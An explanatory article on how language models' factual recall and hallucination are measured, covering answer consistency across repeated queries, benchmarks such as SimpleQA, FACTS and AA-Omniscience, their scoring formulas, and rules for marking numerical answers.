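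A model whose answers vary may still be able to give the right one, even when the question is clear and the model is unchanged. The top models in Humanity's First Exam could solve practically every question but still got some wrong on some tries. One of Street's photographs showed a crema catalana, a Spanish dessert. Gemini 3.1 Pro named it correctly in 3.4% of queries, while the other three models called it crème brûlée every time. Taking Gemini's most common answer would have discarded the correct one.

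When the answer is a number, the variation between replies helps show whether the model has learned a particular figure. Replies of 2,417, 2,400 and "nearly 2,500" suggest that it has learned one, perhaps roughly the right one, and is rounding it, while replies of 350, 1,284 and 2,417 suggest that it hasn't.

### What an unchanged answer reveals

It is less safe to infer that a stable answer is right. In the 2025 results from Cicek and colleagues, ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of hypotheses. It was right on 84% of those, compared with 54% of those where its answers were mixed. Consistency is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but about one stable answer in six was wrong, and repeating the question would not have exposed the error.

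Greater consistency can make errors harder to catch. ChatGPT got 13.9% of the hypotheses wrong all ten times in both 2024 and 2025, while its occasional errors became rarer. These repeated errors therefore rose from 59% of all its wrong answers to 70%. A user who checked answers by repeating the question would have missed a larger share of the mistakes in 2025, even though the model had improved.

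Repeating a question should detect guessing somewhat better when the answer is a number than when it is true or false. Two true-or-false guesses agree at least half the time by chance, but two guesses at a four-digit number rarely do. If a model gives 2,417 ten times out of ten, at a setting that allows its answers to vary, it has probably learned the figure. The figure may still be out of date or belong to a different question.

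A model can give nearly the same wrong number every time. The two slices of bread in Street's cheese sandwich contained 40 grams of carbohydrate, according to the packet, and the cheese added almost nothing. Across 510 queries, Claude answered about 28 grams, with a coefficient of variation of 0.3%. Every answer was too low, possibly because it assumed thinner bread. Claude also called a Bakewell tart a "Linzer torte" in all 510 queries about that photograph.

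Consistency and accuracy are also only loosely related across models. On the five meals with the most reliable reference values, Claude, the most consistent model, never made an error equivalent to more than two units of insulin. But GPT-5.4 made such errors in 37% of queries and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 12%, even though Gemini's answers usually varied slightly more.

Street also had the models rate their own confidence from 0 to 1. Claude's ratings had no correlation with its accuracy, and those of the other three had only a weak one. He concludes that the spread of repeated answers is the only reliable sign of uncertainty. A wide spread is a useful sign, but for the sandwich Claude's spread was almost zero and its answer was still 30% too low.

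People seldom ask the same question hundreds of times, and a few identical answers don't rule out that the model often gives a different one. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three tries will all match about 73% of the time, and ten will all match about 35% of the time.

Asking a different chatbot helps only if it makes different mistakes. Both Gemini models also gave about 28 grams for the sandwich, so three models from two companies gave the same wrong figure. GPT-5.4 averaged 74 grams, which was further from the true value than the other three.

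## How do benchmarks measure factual recall and hallucination?

Repeating a question can show that a model's answers vary, but not whether any of them is true. To check that, researchers ask questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with rules for marking the replies. The main benchmarks of factual recall ask for short answers, such as names, dates and numbers, which the model has to give from memory. They provide much of the evidence on how often models answer wrongly when they could have said "I don't know".

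### Writing the questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, set the pattern for later benchmarks. One of its 4,326 questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that each question needed a single, indisputable answer that would not change. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead, and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". These rules would exclude a question such as "How many regulations apply to bakeries?"

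To establish each reference answer, a second person answered the question without seeing the first person's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and their sources included at least two different websites. A third person then answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 and attributed 15 to grader mistakes, 13 to mistakes by the third person, and 28 to faulty questions or reference answers. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. The researchers concluded that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty.

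SimpleQA's question writers also had to make the questions hard. They saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one model got it wrong. Most later benchmarks also select for difficulty, because a benchmark that every model passes cannot show which is best. This makes their scores a poor measure of everyday reliability. A model that gets 60% of SimpleQA wrong will do much better on the questions people usually ask.

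Selecting for difficulty also tends to collect bad questions, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is false. Suppose 30 of 1,000 draft questions have false reference answers and a model gets 70% of the other 970 right. Keeping only the questions it fails leaves 291 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to about 9%.

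### Marking the replies

A benchmark with thousands of questions and dozens of models produces too many replies for people to mark, so another language model marks them. SimpleQA uses a ChatGPT model, which is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

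Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies and disagreed with only two of the marks. An error rate that low hardly matters for a model that fails half the questions, but it matters much more for one that is nearly always right, because marking errors then make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong. For example, among the third person's 1,000 answers, more than a quarter of those that the grader marked wrong were right.

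In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% incorrectly, and left 1% unanswered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% incorrectly, and left 35% unanswered. Wei and colleagues combined these figures into an F-score, 2c/(2c + 2i + n), where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unanswered questions. This is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o and Claude received similar scores, 38 and 35, although GPT-4o gave about 70% more wrong answers.

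The F-score also rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues note that answering always improves a model's expected score when its chance of being right is above 50%. Their formula implies a lower threshold, about half the model's current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40 raises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 20%.

The same questions were used to study calibration. When asked to state its confidence as a percentage, every model tested overstated it. Each question was also put to the models 100 times, and the more often a model gave its most common answer, the more often that answer was right. For o1-preview, the best calibrated of these 2024 models, the answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy.

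### Repairing SimpleQA

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers, ambiguous questions and a lot of repetition. For example, 119 of the original questions asked when various towns in Colombia were founded. Their paper, *SimpleQA Verified*, reports how Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored after each step of the clean-up.

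| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop sources that restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range around numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
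| Remove questions that all leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Better reference answers and fairer marking of numbers raised the same model's score by 4.4 points, and removing 73 easy questions then lowered it by 2.8. The clean-up also suggests that SimpleQA had more faults than OpenAI had estimated. Haas and colleagues discarded 12% of the questions (145 of 1,218) because the questions were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. But their standard may have been stricter than OpenAI's, and they had repeatedly favoured questions that models failed, which would have raised the share of faulty ones.

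The models used for that selection were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old one, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each dropped at least 4 points, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. A benchmark made of questions that particular models fail is harder for those models. It may also be harder for closely related models, which could explain the two Claude results, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not drop.

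Haas and colleagues also rewrote the grader's instructions. In one example from SimpleQA's original instructions, a model guesses that Barack Obama's daughters are either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The original instructions count this reply as incorrect, but the new ones count a very similar reply as not attempted because the model never settles on an answer. A model that often replies this way would therefore appear to hallucinate less on the new version of the benchmark, even though the model is the same.

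In the September 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F-score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 with 52.3. Models with similar F-scores can differ widely in how many false answers they give. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2, but Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 16% of all questions, while Gemini Flash attempted 96.9% and gave wrong answers to 69%, about four times as many.

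### Searches, leaks and instructions

Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools such as web search. A score is therefore evidence of recall only if the model had no tools, and published scores don't always include that information. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 44 scores on the original SimpleQA, all reported by the models' developers and none verified. The average is 37.8%, and the highest is 97.1%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. If about 3% of the reference answers are faulty, even a perfect model would score only about 97%. One possible explanation for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score is that the model used a search tool.

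A high score could also mean that the model had already seen the questions. SimpleQA is public, so its questions and answers can end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. A model may fairly learn a fact from an encyclopedia, since the benchmark measures recall of such facts. But a model that has learned the test's own answers will score better without knowing more about anything else. In *SimpleQA Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI says it suspects contamination in Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a Chinese model.

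Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself and reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score. On 27 August 2026 it began adding an instruction not to abstain, and it retired the scores it had measured without one. The instruction makes sense for measuring how much a model can recall, because a cautious model no longer loses marks for declining questions it could have answered. But the new scores can't show how often the model would have declined to answer without the instruction. Two scores on the same 1,000 questions may therefore differ because of the instructions as well as the models.

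### The memory-only part of FACTS

Google published a larger set of tests, FACTS, in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts, which cover questions about images, answers from memory, answers found by searching, and answers based on a supplied document. The memory-only part, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions, half of them public. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, keeps the rest private and tests the models, so a developer cannot train on the whole set (Google DeepMind, 2025).

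The questions reflect what many users want to know, but Cheng and colleagues chose the less common of these topics, such as the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. Every answer is in Wikipedia, which developers have probably used for training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, supplied the provisional answers. Five open-weight models (which anyone can download) then answered the questions from memory, and Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions that all five got wrong. Selecting with these models avoided singling out the commercial models that Google was about to test. Finally, three people checked each question and answer, and discarded or corrected the bad ones.

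Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the reference answers and also grades each reply three times. This looks like a conflict of interest, because Google models came first and second. Cheng and colleagues checked for it with a panel of graders from Google, OpenAI and xAI, which produced the same ranking. The people who checked the reference answers could also overrule Gemini.

The table gives some of the results from December 2025. The last column is 100% minus the first two, so it may include a few replies that the grader could not classify.

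| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% |

OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 but gave a third more wrong answers. GPT-5 mini had the smallest share of wrong answers in the table, but it also had the lowest accuracy and abstained most often. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead with 78.9% correct, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

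### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarks described so far record abstentions, but their main scores give little or no credit for them. *AA-Omniscience* counts a wrong answer as worse than no answer. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The original version, from November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

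Software built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or removed the unclear ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it dropped a question about the exact date a programming language's documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. One of the questions is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case.

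Using GPT-5 to write the questions made it easy to produce thousands of them, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its wording may suit OpenAI's models. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

The models being tested have no tools. Their instructions are to give just the answer, and to say so if they don't know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A grading model then sorts the replies into four groups: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). A reply that is right but less precise than the question requires counts as partly correct. Two formulas turn these counts into scores:

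Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, an incorrect one subtracts a point, and any other reply adds nothing. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one.

A model that answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 incorrectly and abstains on 20 has a net score of 55 − 25 = 30 and a hallucination rate of 25/(25 + 20), or 56%. A model that answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly has a net score of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains. Its hallucination rate would still be 100% if it answered 99 correctly and one incorrectly.

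### The first results, with three denominators

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only three had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The first two columns of this table come from their results and from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other two are calculated from those. GPT-5, for example, answered 39% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, which is 49% of all questions.

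| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

The last column doesn't account for partly correct answers, which have no separate figures. The announcement gives Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, and Jackson and colleagues give 26%.

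Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models tested and the lowest share of wrong answers in the table, because it gave far fewer answers. But it has the worst figure in the last column. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than GPT-5 was.

The share of all questions that a model answers falsely is useful to someone about to ask a question, while someone who has just read an answer needs the share of given answers that are false. The hallucination rate is more useful to developers who want to know whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. People often mistakenly quote it as the share of a model's answers that are false. For example, the claim that "GPT-5 hallucinates 81% of the time" is false even for these very hard questions.

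The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. It answered falsely on 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 15 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 75 right, still gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 5, so its rate rises to 20/25, or 80%.

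Rankings by net score depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. By the figures in the table, GPT-5 scored about −10 and Haiku about −6 with a penalty of one point. With a penalty of half a point, GPT-5 would lead by about 14 to 5, and the two would tie at roughly 0.83 points. A one-point penalty is simple, but it is far too low for some uses, such as answering questions about medicine doses. Wei and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty to suit the use. With a penalty of nine points, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it gives are right.

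### The October 2026 revision

Models improved so much within a year that Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

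In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable was wrong on 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not get right, was 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. About 13% of the answers Fable gave were wrong.

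Fable has the three highest net scores, with 67, 65 and 64 at different settings. With 3,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way from chance alone, so the order of the three means little.

Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B with 8%. The rate's denominator leaves out the questions a model gets right, so the model's share of wrong answers among all questions can only be lower than its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon was therefore wrong on no more than about 4% of the questions, a third of Fable's share. But its net score was no higher than 64, so it can't have answered more than about two-thirds correctly, which is less than Fable did. With a penalty of nine points per wrong answer, Fable would score about −29, and Gemini 4 Argon would score higher than that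 with any accuracy above about 5%.

LFM3-1.7B's name indicates that it has 1.7 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, whereas the largest models have trillions. Models this small recall few obscure facts, so its low hallucination rate probably means that it abstains on nearly every question. If its accuracy were 5%, for example, it would answer 7.6% of the questions wrongly and give no full answer to the other 87%.

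Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26% in 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2's 57% in 2026 come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that Anthropic's models have started to hallucinate more. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because it leaves out the easy questions. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, for a net score of 68. If 30 of the questions it got right are removed, its net score falls to 54. Its hallucination rate stays at 60%, because that rate excludes correct answers.

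A new grader can also change the scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for some of its tests in August, scores rose slightly although the models had not changed. The original instructions for grading AA-Omniscience were not entirely consistent. Under those instructions, "100.2 million" counted as correct when the reference answer was 100 million, but "28.1 million" counted as only partly correct when the reference answer was 28 million.

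The company again published some of the questions and kept the rest private. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models had almost the same net scores on both groups, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This shows that the public questions are a fair sample, so a future model that does much better on them than on the private ones has probably trained on them.

A model's answers to single questions can change from run to run, but the changes largely cancel out over thousands of questions, so the total score is much steadier. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each, and the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005. They probably calculated this before multiplying the score by 100, which would make it less than half a point on the scale from −100 to 100. A deviation of 0.005 on that scale seems too small, since it would be less than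 a third of the value of one question.

### Rewarding silence

A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a net score of zero on AA-Omniscience. In November 2025, that score would have ranked fourth out of 36, above GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues point this out, and add that no model came close to always declining to answer, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. The top score is now 67, and a score of zero would no longer rank near the top.

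Abstaining still earns points in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. AA-Omniscience contributes 15 of the index's 100 points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. A program that always abstained would get the full 5. A model that answered every question would get nothing for its hallucination rate, so it would need 50% accuracy to match that score. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 10 of the 15 points.

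It is also hard to tell whether a model abstains at the right moments. AA-Omniscience counts every "I don't know" the same way, even when the model could have recalled the fact. To separate good abstentions from bad ones, *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 960 questions that have answers with 240 that have none. Some of the unanswerable questions are about invented people or events, and others leave out a detail that the answer depends on. The study tested nine fairly small open-weight models.

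Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Llama-3-8B almost never abstained on answerable questions, but it also answered 89% of the unanswerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B had the best balance, abstaining on 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones. Changing the wording of the instructions shifted Llama's overall score by up to 16 percentage points, so such tests partly measure how a model responds to a particular prompt.

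The wording of the unanswerable questions may also have shown that they were unanswerable. Meng and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise them from wording alone. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, it would rank the unanswerable one as more likely to be unanswerable about 98% of the time. Its clues included words such as "observatory" and "festival". A language model could use the same clues, so its abstentions don't prove that it can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

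Meng and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, but they divide the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience would be about 13% by that definition, instead of 57%.

### When the model has the text in front of it

Some hallucination rates have nothing to do with memory. In these tests the model receives a document and has to summarise it or answer questions about it, and the researchers check whether its reply is faithful to the text. The FACTS suite includes a test of this kind alongside the memory-only one, which allows a direct comparison. People wrote the tasks around documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and told the models to use nothing but the document. These are the percentages of replies that passed, as Cheng and colleagues report them:

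| Model | From memory | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 69.0% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 58.3% |

When answering from memory, o3 was right nearly twice as often as Claude 4.5 Opus, but Claude passed far more often when the models were given a document. GPT-5 mini was the weakest of the five models from memory, yet it beat o3 by 22 points with a document. These results show that a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on the other. Comparing a model's scores across the two columns doesn't show which task it is better at, because the memory questions ask for a single fact and the document tasks call for long replies.

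The two kinds of test also define errors differently. A model that copied the Competitive Enterprise Institute's mistaken count of Federal Register notices from a document would pass a test of faithfulness to that document, because the figure appears there, but it would fail a test of recall if it gave the same figure from memory.

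## How should a numerical answer be marked, and are numbers harder to recall than other facts?

A number can be nearly right, so whoever designs the test has to decide how much error to accept, whereas a grader checking a footballer's name only has to decide whether it is the right footballer. The margin allowed changes scores and can change which of two models ranks higher. It also affects any claim that language models recall numbers less well than names or places.

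### Four ways to mark the same replies

Suppose, in an invented example, that exactly 2,400 rules govern X, and that three replies give the number as 2,417, 2,500 and 24,000.

An exact-match rule accepts only 2,400, so all three replies fail. A percentage tolerance accepts any reply within a fixed percentage of the true value. Relative error is the difference between the reply and the true value, divided by the true value. Logarithmic error is the absolute value of log₁₀(reply ÷ true value), so a reply ten times too large or too small has a logarithmic error of 1.

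| Rule | 2,417 | 2,500 | 24,000 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | fail | fail | fail | 0% pass |
| Within 1% | pass | fail | fail | 33% pass |
| Within 5% | pass | pass | fail | 67% pass |
| Relative error | 0.7% | 4.2% | 900% | mean 302% |
| Logarithmic error | 0.003 | 0.018 | 1 | mean 0.34 |

The same replies therefore have a pass rate of zero, a third or two-thirds, depending on the marking rule. The mean relative error comes almost entirely from the 24,000, so the median, 4.2%, is much lower.

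The marking rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the correct answer is 2,400. Model A gives it nine times out of ten and answers 24,000 once, while model B answers 2,500 every time. A wins by 90% to zero on exact match, but B wins by 100% to 90% with a 5% tolerance. B also has the lower mean relative error, at 4.2% against 90%. A is the better choice for someone who has to quote the official figure, while B is better for someone who wants a rough idea and cannot check for a wild error.

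Relative error penalizes high guesses more than low ones. If the truth is 2,400, a reply of 24,000 has an error of 900%, but a reply of 240 has an error of only 90%. Even a reply of zero has an error of only 100%, so a model can lower its average error by guessing low when it is uncertain. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), a test on country statistics, avoids this by dividing the difference between the reply and the truth by the larger of the two. The error then always lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.9 for both 240 and 24,000. But an answer a thousand times too large has an error of 0.999, barely more than the 0.9 for one ten times too large. Base-10 logarithmic error separates them clearly, at 3 and 1.

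None of these measures suits every kind of number. If a country gains 2,000 jobs in a month and the reply is 12,000, the relative error is 500%, although 10,000 jobs is a small miss for a large economy. Logarithms do not work for zero or for negative numbers, such as a loss of jobs. For rates such as unemployment, testers usually report the difference in percentage points. For years, a percentage tolerance is nearly useless, because 1914 is within 1.3% of 1939.

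Comparing the digits as text would be worse than any of these rules. It would treat 24,000 as closer to 2,400 than 2,417 is, because 24,000 adds one zero and 2,417 changes two digits. Moayeri and colleagues found a reply that was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten, and note that a very small difference in tokens can change the value greatly.

### When a rounded answer is only partly correct

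One question in AA-Omniscience shows how its "partly correct" mark applies to numbers. It asks for the higher heating value of coal coke (the heat a given amount of this fuel releases when it burns) in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

| Reply | Mark | Difference from 24.8 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | correct | none | 1 |
| 25 | partly correct | 0.8% | 0 |
| 28.0 | incorrect | 12.9% | −1 |
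| "I'm not certain" | not attempted | | 0 |

A 1% tolerance would accept 25, and a 20% tolerance would also accept 28.0. Marking 25 more strictly is fair in one respect, since the question asked for a decimal place. But 25 would be good enough for many purposes, and it earns no more credit than a reply that admits ignorance.

Jackson and colleagues told the grading model that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. But one of their own examples breaks this rule by accepting 1.75 metres for a man's height of 1.73, which is 1.2% off. The coal coke reply of 25 is closer to its true value but gets a lower mark. Section numbers, versions and other identifiers must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect when the answer is version 1.5.0 of a programming library.

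Graders mark names more leniently than numbers. If the reference answer is "Hyung Won Chung", the grader may accept "Hyong Won Chong" as a typing error. The grader doesn't accept a single wrong digit in a year or version number, because the result is a different year or version. A model that recalls names and numbers equally well could score lower on numbers for this reason alone.

### Marking a range

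In an interval test, the tester asks the model for a range that it is, say, 90% sure contains the true value. The share of ranges that contain the true value, measured over many questions, is called the coverage. If the coverage of the 90% ranges is only 60%, the model is overconfident.

Coverage alone is easy to game. A model could answer "between zero and a trillion" to nine questions and "between 1 and 2" to the tenth, and get a coverage of 90% without knowing anything. Testers therefore reward narrow ranges too. One common formula, the Winkler score, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

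Score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

Here α is the allowed chance of a miss, which is 0.1 for a 90% range and 0.01 for a 99% range. Lower scores are better. If the truth is 2,400, the range 2,000 to 3,000 scores 1,000. The range 2,410 to 2,420 is only 10 wide but misses by 10. As a 90% range it scores 10 + 20 × 10 = 210, which is better than the wide range that contained the truth. As a 99% range it scores 10 + 200 × 10 = 2,010, because the penalty for a miss is larger when the range is supposed to miss less often.

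FermiEval, a 2025 benchmark by Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, uses this approach for Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that hardly anyone knows, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Epstein and colleagues then used the errors on other questions to adjust the ranges, which raised coverage to 99%. The 65% figure describes models that are now old.

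Fermi questions, like the carbohydrate counts from food photographs, test estimation rather than recall. A model may well be overconfident in its estimates but justifiably confident in figures it has memorised, or the other way round, so coverage on Fermi questions does not predict coverage on questions about a register of rules.

Repeating a question produces a different kind of range, which shows how much the replies vary. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten times for each quarter's US economic figures and drew a 95% band around the average reply. The bands for inflation were narrow, but for years before 1990 the replies were often half a percentage point to a full point too high.

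### Country statistics

Moayeri and colleagues asked 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, for 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes on about 200 countries. The statistics included population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person, and each model was asked 2,225 questions. The prompt showed an example for Switzerland and told the model to give only a number.

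Most models had an average error near 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the best had 0.19. If the truth is 2,400, an error of 0.4 means a reply of 1,440 or 4,000. Errors varied a lot between statistics, and the lowest by any model was 3.6% for population and 5.8% for access to electricity. The electricity figure may overstate the model's recall, because access is at or near 100% in many countries and a model can score well on those by always answering 100%.

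The average error also rose steadily from high-income to low-income countries. By region, it was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank publishes the same statistics for all of these countries, so a lack of any source cannot explain the gap. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text matters, but they did not test this.

Part of the error came from the reference answers. To include as many countries as possible, Moayeri and colleagues used the average of the past three years, which may differ from every figure the World Bank published. When they compared the replies with single years instead, 13 of the 20 models came closest to the data for 2021. Those models may have recalled a real figure that was slightly out of date. The average errors also leave out the 11% of replies that software could not extract a number from, so declining to answer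 did not count against a model.

Some replies named the World Bank as their source, although the instructions were to give only a number. In 650 such cases the average error was 0.47, so naming the right source did not make the figure more accurate.

Nobody appears to have repeated WorldBench with models from 2026. Its error sizes describe models that are now three years old.

### Company revenues

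Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, repeating a single question with different company names and years. They asked for the revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies in various years from 1980 to 2022, which made 197,011 questions. They counted a reply as right if it was within 10% of the true figure and as a hallucination if it was further off. They put replies without a number in a separate group.

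Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, answered correctly for 54% of companies for the year 2017 but only 6% for 1995, although companies' filings are online for both years. Because the mix of companies changes over time, Shah and colleagues also looked at 430 companies that were listed in all 43 years, and the models again did better on recent years. Smaller samples with GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed similar trends, though all these models are now old.

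Company size mattered as much as date. For Llama-3-70B, the odds of a right answer were about 2.7 times as high for a company with ten times the market value. If the model was right 20% of the time for companies of one size, it would be right about 41% of the time for companies ten times as large. The odds of a wrong figure also rose, by about a fifth. Both could rise because the model gave a number more often for larger, better-known companies, and only some of the extra answers were right.

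The 10% tolerance makes it hard to tell what the model had learned. If a company grows by 5% a year, its revenue for the year before or after is also within 10% of the right answer. A model that has learned only the company's rough size can therefore be marked correct without having learned that year's figure. Shah and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with tolerances of 5% and 20%, and the effects of date and company size remained. That makes the pattern more trustworthy, but does not show how many exact figures the model could recall.

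The same pattern appeared in a small test in which Shah and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B how many points Spanish football clubs had finished a season with. They accepted answers within 5% of the correct total. The model did better on recent seasons, on clubs that finished higher, and on the top division.

### Unemployment, share prices and other economic data

Newspapers, banks and governments repeat the main economic figures many times, so these should be among the easiest numbers to recall. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for US figures from January 1990 onwards, at a temperature of zero. The model's training data ended in October 2023, which allowed a comparison between figures it could have learned and figures it could not. These are the average errors:

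| Figure | Up to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 share index, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Monthly change in jobs | 66.3% | 97.4% |

The first four rows show very good recall. The jobs row has an average error of 66.3%, but the average error was 0.00% for the 108 months up to September 2023. Over the whole period from 1990, GPT-4o judged correctly in 96% of months whether the change was above 200,000. The 66.3% probably comes largely from earlier months in which employment barely changed, so a modest miss was a large percentage of the true figure.

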